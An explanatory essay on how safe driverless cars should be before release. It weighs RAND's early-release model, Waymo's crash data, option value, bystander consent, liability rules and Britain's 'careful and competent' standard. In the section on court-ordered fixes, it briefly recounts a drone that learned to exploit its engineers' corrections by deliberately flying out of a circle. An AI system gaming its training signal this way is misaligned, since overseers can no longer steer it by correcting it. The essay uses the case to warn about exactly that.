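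Annual US road deaths are now below 40,000. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* gives 39,254 deaths for 2024 and about 36,640 for 2025. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 16,750 deaths, 425 fewer than a year earlier. At the 2025 toll, the three-year wait means about 2,200 more deaths. That number will fall if roads keep getting safer without driverless cars.

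The example also assumes that releasing the first system early doesn't change when the better one arrives. The better system saves 3,200 people a year, 2,400 more than the first. If engineers' work on the early cars delayed it by a year, the whole gain from early release would disappear. If experience on the road brought it forward by a year, the gain would double. The gain also depends on the company being able to upgrade the early cars. If they stayed only 20 percent safer and took the places of better ones, the extra deaths would cancel the gain within a year of the better system's arrival.

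Driverless cars do a tiny share of American driving at present. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, and the company now reports 271.3 million through June, a pace of about 200 million a year. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year. At the current national rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, about two people would die over the distance Waymo covers in a year, so taking all its cars off the road for a year would lead to about two additional deaths at most. Estimates of hundreds of thousands of lives lost depend on how much driving such cars might do decades from now.

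### The RAND study

The best-known estimate comes from *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND report that compared allowing automated vehicles on the road once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates yearly road deaths in a future with automated vehicles and in one without. The user has to supply the assumptions, including how fast total driving grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when automated vehicles arrive and how widely they spread. Other assumptions cover how safe the automated vehicles are at first and later, whether owners can upgrade them, and whether they lead people to travel more. The model doesn't predict any of these, so its results show only what follows from the user's assumptions.

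Kalra and Groves tried 500 sets. Early release could save thousands more lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. It did better in most scenarios in the short term and in all of them in the long term, as RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) explains. (RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a driverless-vehicle start-up, and wrote that neither he nor his companies had influenced the report.)

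RAND describes two of the scenarios in detail. In one, people can buy cars in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than human drivers. The cars are about 90 percent safer by 2035 and do 80 percent of US driving after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators insist on near-perfection and the cars arrive in 2040. They spread faster, reaching 80 percent of driving in 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

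A much cruder calculation gives a similar result and makes it easier to see what accounts for the lives lost by waiting. The table assumes that there would be 40,000 deaths a year without driverless cars, and that adoption and safety each rise at a constant rate.

| Release | Lives saved by 2035 | By 2050 | By 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, 10% safer, rising to 90% by 2035; 80% of driving after 40 years | 57,000 | 300,000 | 840,000 |
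| 2040, 90% safer; 80% of driving after 30 years | 0 | 48,000 | 432,000 |
| 2035, 90% safer; 80% of driving after 30 years | 0 | 108,000 | 576,000 |
| 2035, 90% safer; 80% of driving after 15 years | 0 | 216,000 | 792,000 |

As in RAND's version, waiting until 2040 saves about half as many lives. But only 7 percent of the lives saved in the first row are saved in the first 15 years, when the cars are still improving and few people have one. Delaying everything in that row by one year would save 28,800 fewer lives by 2070, because it would remove the final year, when the cars do most of the driving. So the number of lives lost to delay depends mainly on whether waiting now would postpone mass adoption later. Waiting saves almost as many lives if people adopt a better car much faster, as in the last row. That seems unlikely for private cars, which people keep for many years, but less so for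 taxis.

The study also predates any driverless service at scale. When Waymo opened its service to the public in 2020, it offered taxi rides in Phoenix rather than cars that people could buy.

### What the model takes for granted

Harvey Rosenfield, founder of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, had already called the promised reductions in deaths and injuries "simply speculation", according to the group's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. That was fair in 2017, but there is now more evidence about several of the study's assumptions.

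The policy of early release assumes regulators can recognise a car that is 10 percent safer than people. Kalra admitted that nobody had an accepted way to do this. A fleet would need to have about 350 injury crashes to show with 95 percent confidence that it has 10 percent fewer than human drivers would, because a smaller count can easily be off by 10 percent through chance. At the human crash rate that Waymo uses, that would take about 100 million miles, which no company could drive before release.

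Waymo's early record shows how hard it can be to confirm that a system is safer than people. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group independent of Waymo. In 2021 Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix had 3.05 crashes per million miles that a person would probably have reported to the police, against 4.42 for human drivers. This 31 percent difference rests on a single Waymo crash in about 330,000 miles, so Waymo's true rate could have been anything from almost zero to nearly four times the human one. Large improvements are much easier to confirm. If a fleet had 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, this would usually be clear within a few million miles.

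RAND also assumed that cars improve faster when they drive more, so in the table they reach 90 percent in 2035 after early release but only in 2040 otherwise. Without that five-year difference, waiting would lead to 264,000 extra deaths instead of 408,000, so the assumption accounts for about a third of the extra deaths.

Waymo's results so far give little support to the idea that wider use makes self-driving cars much safer. The company's cars had 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), and 82 percent fewer over 271 million, which is little change for 38 times the driving. The comparison is imperfect because the cars moved into new cities and had little room left to improve. Many of the remaining crashes are also hard for Waymo to prevent. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was not the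 main cause in 54 of the 64 more serious crashes they studied. Still, Waymo seems to have done most of its learning before it carried many passengers. Wider use did expose particular faults that crash rates don't show, such as driving past stopped school buses.

An early disaster could set adoption back. Kalra also worried about a backlash, which she told RAND "could grind the industry to a halt", and she thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Teoh and colleagues describe two crashes that were enough to shut down driverless programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that California regulators fined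 Cruise after concluding that it had been less than truthful about the crash, and that General Motors closed it in December 2024.

The Cruise crash happened in San Francisco, yet Waymo's driverless cars still went from driving 70,000 miles there in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. So the crash mainly set back Cruise, which had made things worse by not being frank.

In the rough calculation above, a disaster soon after launch would have to set driverless cars back by 14 or 15 years to lead to as many deaths as waiting until 2040. But few regulators would consider a 20-year wait. A three-year wait would lead to about 86,000 more deaths by 2070. A 10 percent chance of a disaster that kept driverless cars off the roads for the whole period would lead to 84,000 on average. If three more years of work could remove that chance, waiting would be about as good as releasing the cars immediately. The risk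 of a backlash is therefore a weak argument for demanding near-perfection, but it can justify a short delay to fix a fault that might lead to a horrifying crash.

The final assumption is about which drivers robotaxis replace. Robotaxis compete with taxi and Uber drivers, who may be safer than average. One report claimed that robotaxis in New York could cause more deaths and serious injuries than the city's for-hire vehicles. Miller, who writes Changing Lanes, says this is wrong. Waymo says that nobody has published the crash and mileage data needed to compare its cars with taxis or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

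Robotaxis may also add driving, through new trips or by travelling empty between passengers. A car with 20 percent fewer crashes per mile can drive 1.25 miles for every human mile it replaces before crashes start to rise. For a car with 82 percent fewer, the limit is about 5.6 miles. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. If half of all robotaxi miles were empty, each passenger mile would take two miles of driving, and a robotaxi that was 20 percent safer per mile would cause 60 percent more crashes than passengers driving themselves. One that was 82 percent safer would still cause 64 percent fewer. Human taxis also drive empty, so robotaxis would compare better with them than with passengers driving themselves. The case for releasing a slightly better system therefore depends much more on how people use it than the case for releasing a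 far better one does.

### Waymo's crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025), Waymo's peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles, sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, against a human benchmark of 3.77. That is 82 percent fewer, or a difference of 841 crashes. At intersections, they had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end collisions, where they had 88 injury crashes against 169 for human drivers.

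Waymo built the benchmark from police-reported crashes and state mileage data for the counties where its cars operate. It included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. People don't report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raised the human rate to account for them. It then gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which are often dense and have more crashes.

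Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 82 percent reduction would be about 74 percent. The correction seems reasonable, since companies have to report every injury crash to NHTSA and drivers often don't report theirs. But it uses a national estimate that may not fit these cities.

Teoh and colleagues handled the reporting problem differently. They read accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 percent. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The method relies heavily on judgement, but it provides an independent check on Waymo's benchmark.

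| City | Human injury crashes per million miles: Waymo | Same: Teoh and colleagues | Reduction: Waymo | Reduction: Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% | 81% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% | 77% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% | 76% |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes explains nearly all of the difference between the two human crash rates. In San Francisco, Waymo's human crash rate is five times the IIHS one. Much of this gap is probably due to geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area while Waymo gave most weight to the streets its cars use. Waymo's approach is fairer for taxis that work mostly downtown, but it also makes Waymo's results look better in its best city. The safest conclusion is that the reduction in crashes is large on either benchmark.

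Waymo controls some of the evidence. It has to report crashes, but no national rule requires it to publish its mileage, which is needed to calculate any crash rate. Even the IIHS had to use Waymo's mileage figures. Other companies don't publish their full mileage, so IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) could give no crash rate for them. A good record for Waymo is weak evidence about its competitors. Waymo also decides where and when its cars drive, and it pools the miles from all its software versions, so a bad update could go unnoticed for some time.

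Insurance claims avoid some of these problems, because people who want compensation have a reason to report a crash. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when compared with people driving recent models, so newer cars explain very little of Waymo's advantage.

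Empty cars explain somewhat more of the reduction, because a crash is less likely to injure anyone if one of the vehicles has nobody in it. If the empty Waymo cars in the IIHS study had been in injury crashes as often as the occupied ones, the 81 percent reduction would have been about 74 percent. Making the same adjustment to Waymo's own figure and removing its correction for unreported crashes would still leave about 64 percent fewer injury crashes. All these human baselines include drunk and distracted drivers, so the results don't show how much safer Waymo is than a sober, attentive driver.

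### Whether deaths can be compared yet

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. When Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman called its claims to be saving lives "hype" in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, because at that pace it would have needed about 20 years without a death to show that it matched human drivers. At its mid-2026 pace, it would need about a year and a half, leaving aside the problem of software updates.

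Waymo's figures imply that its cars have been in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where the benchmark predicts 58. Those three include any fatal crashes, except ones for which Waymo is still waiting for a police report. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, which works out at six over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo's cars were as deadly as human drivers, they would still have a 15 percent chance of being in three or fewer fatal crashes. So the record suggests that they kill fewer people but doesn't establish it.

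Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it took the place of the other driver. This is useful evidence, but it comes from the company's own simulator. And because human drivers caused all of these crashes, it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

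None of these figures can simply replace *r* in the formula for the whole country. They come mostly from city streets in five places with little snow, whereas the national toll includes deaths on freeways and country roads and in winter driving. Someone who multiplies 36,640 deaths by 82 percent assumes that Waymo's results for injuries on city streets would hold for deaths everywhere.

### Who bears the loss

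People harmed by delaying driverless cars are *statistical victims*, because nobody can say which of the people who died on US roads in 2025 a driverless car would have saved. The families of those who died may blame a drunk driver or bad luck, but they are unlikely to blame a regulator for being slow. Someone killed by a robotaxi is an *identified victim*, because everyone knows who died, and they also know which company to blame.

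The public sympathizes mainly with identified victims. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman expects a picture of a child on a sled, hit by a robotaxi because its training hadn't covered sleds, to sway the public more than any statistic. In a reply to a reader, Koopman predicted that people would compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time, because "this is what society will demand in practice". This prediction is probably right, but the deaths of people known only through statistics are no less important.

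In the first example, releasing the system that is 20 percent safer would reduce deaths from 4,000 a year to 3,200. Some of the 3,200 would be people whom human drivers would never have hit. Like the hospital patients in the earlier example, they have no special complaint if nobody could have known beforehand who they would be.

The case is different when the risk shifts to people regulators could have identified in advance. Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill a passenger but triple the risk to pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths would rise from about 7,500 a year to 22,500, while total road deaths would fall from about 40,000 to 22,500. Under the formula, this would be 17,500 lives saved. Pedestrians could reasonably object, especially those who can't afford to ride in the cars.

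So regulators should estimate the harm from delay separately for passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's record differs from Koopman's example. The company reports 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 with cyclists where they would have had 65. Teoh and colleagues found no such improvement for cyclists, but they had data on only three crashes, too few to tell a large reduction from a large increase.

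Koopman also worries about patterns of dangerous behaviour, such as driving into floodwater, even when nobody has been hurt. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that critics should compare how often machines make such mistakes with how often they avoid human ones. That comparison is the right one for estimating total harm, but a company that knows about a pattern can still have a duty to fix it. The disagreement with RAND is smaller than it seems. Koopman wants driverless cars to meet several requirements, including obeying traffic laws and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people, but sees no reason to wait for perfection once they do.

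A company is responsible for the people its cars hit in a way that it isn't for people hit by strangers. A regulator can't make that distinction as easily, because governments also license human drivers and decide who may use the roads. Regulators may still be tempted to delay approving robotaxis, since officials are much more likely to face questions about a death caused by a robotaxi they approved than about one that a robotaxi might have prevented.

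Regulators could partly correct for this by publishing an estimate of the harm from delay whenever they hold a system back. Waymo's figures imply that halting its service for a year, at its mid-2026 mileage, would lead to about 600 more injury crashes, around 40 of them serious or fatal, if average human drivers covered the same miles.

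## Whether correctability favours earlier release instead

The ease of correcting AI systems can be used to argue for a lower bar for releasing driverless cars as well as a higher one. The argument for a lower bar is that if a company can fix or withdraw a faulty system within days, releasing it too early is a less serious mistake, so regulators need less evidence before they allow it. Similarly, a family moving to a new city might rent a flat after one visit but want to know much more before buying one.

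### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Environmental economists formalised this reasoning. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, separately that year, studied irreversible choices, such as building on wild land. Keeping such a choice open until more is known has its own value, called *option value*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods.

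Suppose a government can build on a valley now or decide later. Building now brings in $10 million in the first period. In the second period, the buildings will be worth either $60 million more than the untouched valley or $40 million less, with equal probability, and by then everyone will know which.

- Building now is worth 10 + (½ × 60 − ½ × 40) = $20 million.
- Waiting is worth 0 + (½ × 60 + ½ × 0) = $30 million, because the government will build only if the news is good.

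Waiting wins even though building pays on average in both periods. An analyst who overlooked the chance to learn would use the average of $10 million for the second period, value waiting at only $10 million and recommend building at once. Fisher admits to having done this, like generations of cost-benefit analysts. The $20 million by which the analyst undervalues waiting is the option value. In general,

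option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

where E means the average over the ways things might turn out. It can't be negative, because choosing after the news arrives is never worse on average than choosing before.

If the government could clear the valley again at no cost, building now would be worth $10 million + $30 million = $40 million, and waiting would only lose the first $10 million. As *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* states, uncertainty does not affect the timing of a reversible investment.

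The OECD notes that option value requires a chance to learn more, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. People will learn more about the valley whether or not anyone builds there, but they may learn about an AI agent such as a driverless fleet mostly by running it. In that case, they would learn little by waiting and a lot from a release they can reverse.

Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths a year on the miles that a self-driving fleet would take over. The fleet will cause either 80 or 130, nobody knows which, and a better system will replace it in five years whatever happens. Over the five years, a good fleet would save 100 lives, while a bad one would cause 150 extra deaths if it stayed on the road.

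| Time needed to notice and withdraw a bad fleet | Deaths a bad fleet adds | Release saves lives on average if the chance of a bad fleet is below |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever withdraws it | 150 | 40% |
| One year | 30 | 77% |
| Three months | 7.5 | 93% |

So quick withdrawal lets a regulator approve the fleet on much weaker evidence. But the last row assumes that monitoring can identify a bad fleet within three months. In that time a good fleet would cause about 20 deaths and a bad one 32 or 33, and chance could easily hide that difference.

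The table also compares releasing this fleet only with never releasing it. If the fleet is equally likely to be good or bad, and a year of use would reveal which, releasing it now saves 35 lives on average. But if a year of simulation and supervised trials would reveal the same thing, waiting for the results saves 40, because the public is never exposed to a bad fleet. Correctability favours early release only where people can't learn nearly as much without releasing the system.

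Many people will object that a company can reverse its software but not a death. The table does count those deaths as permanent losses, but deaths that occur while a good system waits for approval are permanent too. In the option-value model, irreversibility matters because it removes later choices, which a permanent loss doesn't necessarily do. Still, the objection rightly corrects anyone who says that mistakes with AI agents are easy to undo, because the harm often can't be undone even if the release can. The argument for trying things out is much stronger for an agent that edits files with a backup than for one that drives past children.

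Releases can also become harder to reverse over time. The OECD cites equipment with only one use, such as fishing fleets, as an investment that people can't easily undo. Similarly, if a city's residents sold their cars because robotaxis were so convenient, taking the robotaxis away would be painful.

### Releasing a system that is worse than people

The boldest version of the argument supports releasing a system that still drives worse than people do, because it will improve faster once it is in use. Kalra asked in RAND's article whether to allow automated vehicles on the roads "when they're like teenage drivers" or wait until they are as good as professional drivers.

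In the earlier example, human drivers cause 4,000 deaths a year. A system 20 percent worse would add 800 deaths a year over the same miles, or 2,400 over three years. If the experience leads to a system 80 percent safer than people, that system will save 3,200 lives a year. Early use therefore makes up for the added deaths only if it brings the better system forward by at least nine months (2,400 ÷ 3,200 of a year).

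| Early system | Share of those miles | Extra deaths in three years | How much sooner the better system must arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% worse than people | All | 2,400 | 9 months |
| 5% worse | All | 600 | A little over 2 months |
| 20% worse | 1% | 24 | About 3 days |
| Equal to people | Any | 0 | No sooner |

Nine months is not an absurd amount to hope for, but the third row suggests a way to get it at far lower risk. A trial on 1 percent of the miles would still cover about 3.3 billion miles a year, roughly 16 times what Waymo drives now. Except about the rarest events, engineers would probably learn little from 330 billion miles a year that they couldn't learn from 3.3 billion. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes has also barely changed since its first few million driverless miles. So the need to learn is a much stronger reason for a limited trial than for a general release.

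All these figures are based on the assumption that the learning has to come from public use. If engineers could learn the same things in simulation or in test cars with a safety driver, releasing the worse system would cause 2,400 deaths without speeding up any improvement.

Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mutual Benefit* that simulation alone isn't enough. One of Google's self-driving cars met a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck with a broom, and no plausible simulation would have included her. This shows that the cars have to drive on public roads, but not that they have to do so with nobody at the wheel, because a car with a safety driver would have met her too.

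Supervised trials have their own weaknesses. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safety driver, who was allegedly streaming a television show on her phone. *Where Tech Meets Tort* (Pankey, 2023) reports that the car's automated system would not brake in an emergency just to reduce the force of a crash, and left that to her. People are bad at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene. A good safety driver also takes over before danger develops, so engineers have to guess what the car would have done. Supervision makes learning safer but somewhat slower. Developers who want to skip it should have to show what they can no longer learn from supervised driving.

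### Bystanders as test subjects

Goedicke and colleagues describe road testing of experimental cars as an experiment on everyone the cars meet, because a cyclist in the next lane, unlike a passenger, can't choose whether to take part. They judge this testing by the principles behind the US rules for research on people. The rules cover federally funded research, so they don't bind most car companies, but the principles are widely accepted.

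The principles normally require each person's informed consent. Emergency medicine has had to find a substitute, because an unconscious patient can't agree to try a new treatment. A review board can approve a study without the patient's consent if the researchers consult the community beforehand and publish enough about the results afterwards. For driverless cars, Goedicke and colleagues think a public authority's approval can largely replace individual consent, provided the company gives the authority the information it needs to decide.

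Companies would also have to share safety data. A dangerous junction endangers every company's cars, so if one company keeps its near-crashes there secret, its rivals have to discover the danger by exposing the public to it again. Sharing would also give something back to the people who bear the risk while the company gains the knowledge.

Community approval is a weaker justification here than in medicine, because the unconscious patient may benefit from the treatment, while a cyclist gets nothing directly from meeting a test car. But how much consent matters depends on how much risk the car adds. If it is as safe for cyclists as the human driver it replaces, the cyclist is no worse off and has little to complain about. If it is 20 percent more dangerous, the company is putting the cyclist at extra risk to improve its product. It isn't entitled to do that, even if it has good reason to expect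 that the product will later save many lives.

Defenders of early release reply that new human drivers also learn on public roads, and nobody asks pedestrians to consent. This is partly persuasive. A fleet may even need to learn a lesson only once, while new teenage drivers have to learn it every year. However, almost everyone has been a learner or has a child who will be one, so people impose this risk on one another fairly evenly, whereas a company's shareholders may live nowhere near its test cars. Learners also usually start with an experienced driver beside them, so the comparison supports supervised trials more than unsupervised release.

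Compensation also helps, particularly if injured people don't have to prove the company was careless, but it can't help someone who has died. A company that promises to pay generously still shouldn't release a system it expects to kill more people than human drivers would.

### The motive to test before release

Cheap correction can also make companies less careful. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a software company that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same however many customers receive it. According to the paper's published version, this gives the company a reason to release a buggier product early and patch it once the market has grown.

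In the model, a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. With two competitors, the company that offers customers more value releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, and makes up for it by spending more on patches. Customers can be better off because they get to use the product sooner.

That result is less reassuring for self-driving cars. A bug in a word processor mostly hurts people who chose to buy it, and they can buy something else next time. Pedestrians don't choose which company's cars drive past them, so a company may lose little business by endangering them.

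Whether a company tests before release then depends on how much of the accident costs it expects to pay. In the earlier example, a fault causes 500 accidents a year at $20,000 each. The company can find the fault before release with $3 million of testing, or release the cars and let accidents reveal it after six months, at a cost of $5 million. A company that has to pay the full $5 million will test first. If it expects to pay only half, because some victims never sue and others can't prove their case, releasing first costs it $2.5 million, which is less than testing. Easy repair makes releasing first more tempting, but it saves the company money only because others bear half the cost of the accidents.

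### A moderate release bar and a strict duty to correct

Correctability can support both earlier release and stricter treatment, because the standard for releasing an agent is separate from the standard for managing it afterwards. Mistakes do less harm when they can be corrected, which is a reason to set the bar for release near the human baseline and not far above it. Easier correction is also a reason for a strict duty after release to monitor the agent, fix it and withdraw it if necessary.

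"Near the human baseline" could mean that, on the best estimate, the system is at least as safe as the drivers it would replace, for pedestrians and cyclists as well as passengers. This standard would not require near-certainty that the system causes no more deaths than human drivers, which could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving to establish. But it would rule out a system that is probably more dangerous than human drivers, because the bystanders' objection would then apply in full.

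The lower bar is defensible only if the duty works. In the five-year example with even odds, release on average saves 35 lives if somebody withdraws a bad fleet after a year, but causes 25 extra deaths if nobody does. The "max" in the option-value formula represents a decision that somebody has to make once the results are known, and a company that earns money from every ride is badly placed to make it alone.

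### How the law could enforce the duty

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, has proposed combining testing with correction in the rules for self-driving cars. Pankey explains that US states have different tests for whether a product's design is defective, so manufacturers can't tell how much testing would protect them from lawsuits. Geistfeld thinks this uncertainty slows down a technology that would save lives. He wants NHTSA to set a standard for testing before sale, require software updates after sale when safety or security problems appear, and require warnings about what the cars can't do. Buyers would also see the cost of insuring the car, which would reflect the whole fleet's record.

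Pankey illustrated the update rule with a car that hits a black cat on black tarmac, a situation that never came up in testing. The manufacturer would have to use the data from that collision to improve every car it had sold. She doubted that NHTSA would adopt such a sweeping rule soon.

Geistfeld argues that a manufacturer has clearly met its duty to design a reasonably safe system if testing shows that its self-driving fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. That seems a sensible threshold for protecting a company from claims about its design. But requiring it for release would block a system that prevents a third of deaths. A company could instead be allowed to release such a system but remain open to lawsuits.

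Under Geistfeld's scheme, a person hit by a properly working car that met the federal rules would usually have no claim against its manufacturer. Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, doubt that it makes sense to leave injured people without any remedy. They suggest a stricter approach, in which companies pay for harm their cars cause whether or not anyone was negligent. It would still take account of human drivers' mistakes, since people often run into driverless cars from behind. This approach looks better for a system released under a moderate standard, because a company that pays only for proven carelessness has little reason to search for faults nobody has noticed yet.

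Damages alone may not get a known fault fixed, so courts can also order a company to change its software. Lemley and Casey point out that such an order can reach products customers already have, whereas an order about an ordinary product usually affects only future sales. But the order has to be specific. A judge can't just tell a company to obey the law or stop hitting pedestrians, but could, for example, require a car to stop if the chance of a pedestrian imminently entering the junction is above 0.2 percent. A specific order can backfire, because a car that must avoid pedestrians above all else might stay off quiet city streets altogether and add to the traffic on crowded freeways.

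The company may not know how to comply, either. Lemley and Casey describe engineers who were training a drone to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back inside. The drone learned that flying out of the circle was a good way to reach the middle, so their corrections had taught it to leave.

Lemley and Casey therefore prefer orders that specify a result and let the company work out how to achieve it, with time to test the solution. They warn that code written in a hurry is often bad. They think that when a learned system goes wrong, it may be better to return to a version that worked and retrain from there than to keep patching.

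As a last resort, "Remedies for Robots" proposes a "robot death penalty" for systems that cause unjustified harm nobody can stop in another way. It recommends doing this rarely, because destroying a system also destroys whatever it did well. That is a good reason for caution about permanently deleting the code, but a poor reason to hesitate over a temporary withdrawal, which deletes nothing and gives engineers time to look for the cause.

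They also want the law to push systems to keep improving. A court could compare each system with others of its kind and protect those that are much safer than average, or even shut down the worst 10 percent every year. The shutdown rule could do harm if every fleet were already safer than human drivers, because some passengers of the closed fleets would go back to those drivers. *The Road to Optimal Safety* (Fodouop, 2023) proposes a gentler approach, in which NHTSA would use fleet data and simulation to improve its standards after each crash.

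### Developers who cannot correct quickly

A developer who repairs faults slowly may still be able to withdraw a system quickly, and the speed of withdrawal matters more for the decision to release. The five-year example assumed only that somebody could notice the fleet was bad and take it off the road, not that anyone could repair it. In *Regulating Driving Automation Safety*, Wansley (2024) would use recalls in this way, requiring developers of unreasonably risky systems to restrict where those systems operate until the developers have safer code. He would also require all new vehicles to be able to send safety data and receive updates wirelessly, since neither monitoring nor withdrawal works well without a connection.

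Some developers can't withdraw a system quickly. They may have sold it to owners who refuse updates, put it on a chip that nobody can reach, or published its weights for anyone to copy. The law can also limit withdrawal. Lemley and Casey think a court would go too far if it used a supposed upgrade to disable products owned by people who weren't part of the case.

Releasing a system that is hard to take back is close to an irreversible decision, so the reasons for waiting apply again. The harder a system is to take back, the stronger the evidence should be before release. A small self-driving car company with few engineers might face less demanding requirements if it kept its fleet small, used safety drivers or stayed on a few well-mapped streets, because each of these limits the harm a fault can do if the company is slow to correct it.

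Regulators should test a developer's claim that it can correct faults quickly. Before release, they could plant a fault in a simulated fleet and measure how long the developer takes to notice it, trace the affected versions and stop the cars. A developer that did well could start with a larger fleet or after a shorter trial. This would also give developers less reason to make cars hard to update, since a car that nobody could correct would have to meet a higher standard before it carried passengers.

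## The safety bar regulators set for automated vehicles

Britain plans to allow self-driving cars on its roads once they drive as safely as a careful and competent person. Companies would separately have to keep the cars' software up to date and share what they learn from incidents. New UN rules use almost the same human benchmark and rely heavily on monitoring after release.

### How Britain chose its standard

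The Law Commissions, which review the law for England and Wales and for Scotland, consulted on three possible standards. A self-driving car could have to be:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer overall than the average human driver

According to the Department for Transport, all respondents wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about the rest. In January 2022 the Commissions recommended that ministers publish a standard and left them to decide what it should be.

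A driver who causes no accidents would be an extremely demanding benchmark for a fleet, though it sounds modest. Suppose people cause one crash every 500,000 miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would average 50 years between crashes, so many ordinary drivers never cause one. A fleet ten times as safe that drives 200 million miles a year would still cause 40 crashes a year.

The previous government proposed "competent and careful" as the safety standard for self-driving cars. In its consultation, 56 percent of respondents supported this and 39 percent opposed it. Some opponents doubted that self-driving cars could meet even this standard or that it would reduce collisions, so not all of them were asking for a higher one.

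The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 required principles that aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, and for safer roads overall. Ministers could have set a higher standard, but in June 2026 the Department for Transport proposed the minimum the Act allows. Its *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for human driving too, so people and machines would face the same standard in law. In practice the machines would face a tougher one, because many people on the road are drunk, distracted or careless.

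The draft's ten principles mostly describe how a car should behave. The car should obey traffic law, keep control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, drive predictably and respond to the emergency services. A car that kept driving into coned-off lanes, as Waymo's cars did before California barred them from its freeways, would seem to breach these principles even if it never hit anyone.

Two principles address problems that an overall crash rate can hide. The first is that developers should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, which would rule out cars that save passengers at the expense of pedestrians. The second is that any comparison with human drivers should use people who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, so a developer couldn't pass just by beating an average that includes drunk drivers.

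The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials are too small to produce enough data, police records are unreliable in some areas, and crash figures arrive too late to inform a decision made before release. The department would instead measure crashes after release, in a yearly report on the whole fleet.

### The reasons for going no higher

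The Department for Transport argues that nobody has defined a standard above "careful and competent" or shown how to measure one. When it asked what a higher standard would look like, many of the answers described ordinary careful driving. But "careful and competent" has no agreed measure either, and people in the department's own workshops found the phrase ambiguous. Some suggestions for a higher bar were more precise. One, reported in the department's summary of the 80 responses, was to react faster than the 1.6 seconds that courts consider reasonable for a human driver. The difficulty of measurement is a good reason to avoid a crash-rate target, but it doesn't show how high the bar should be.

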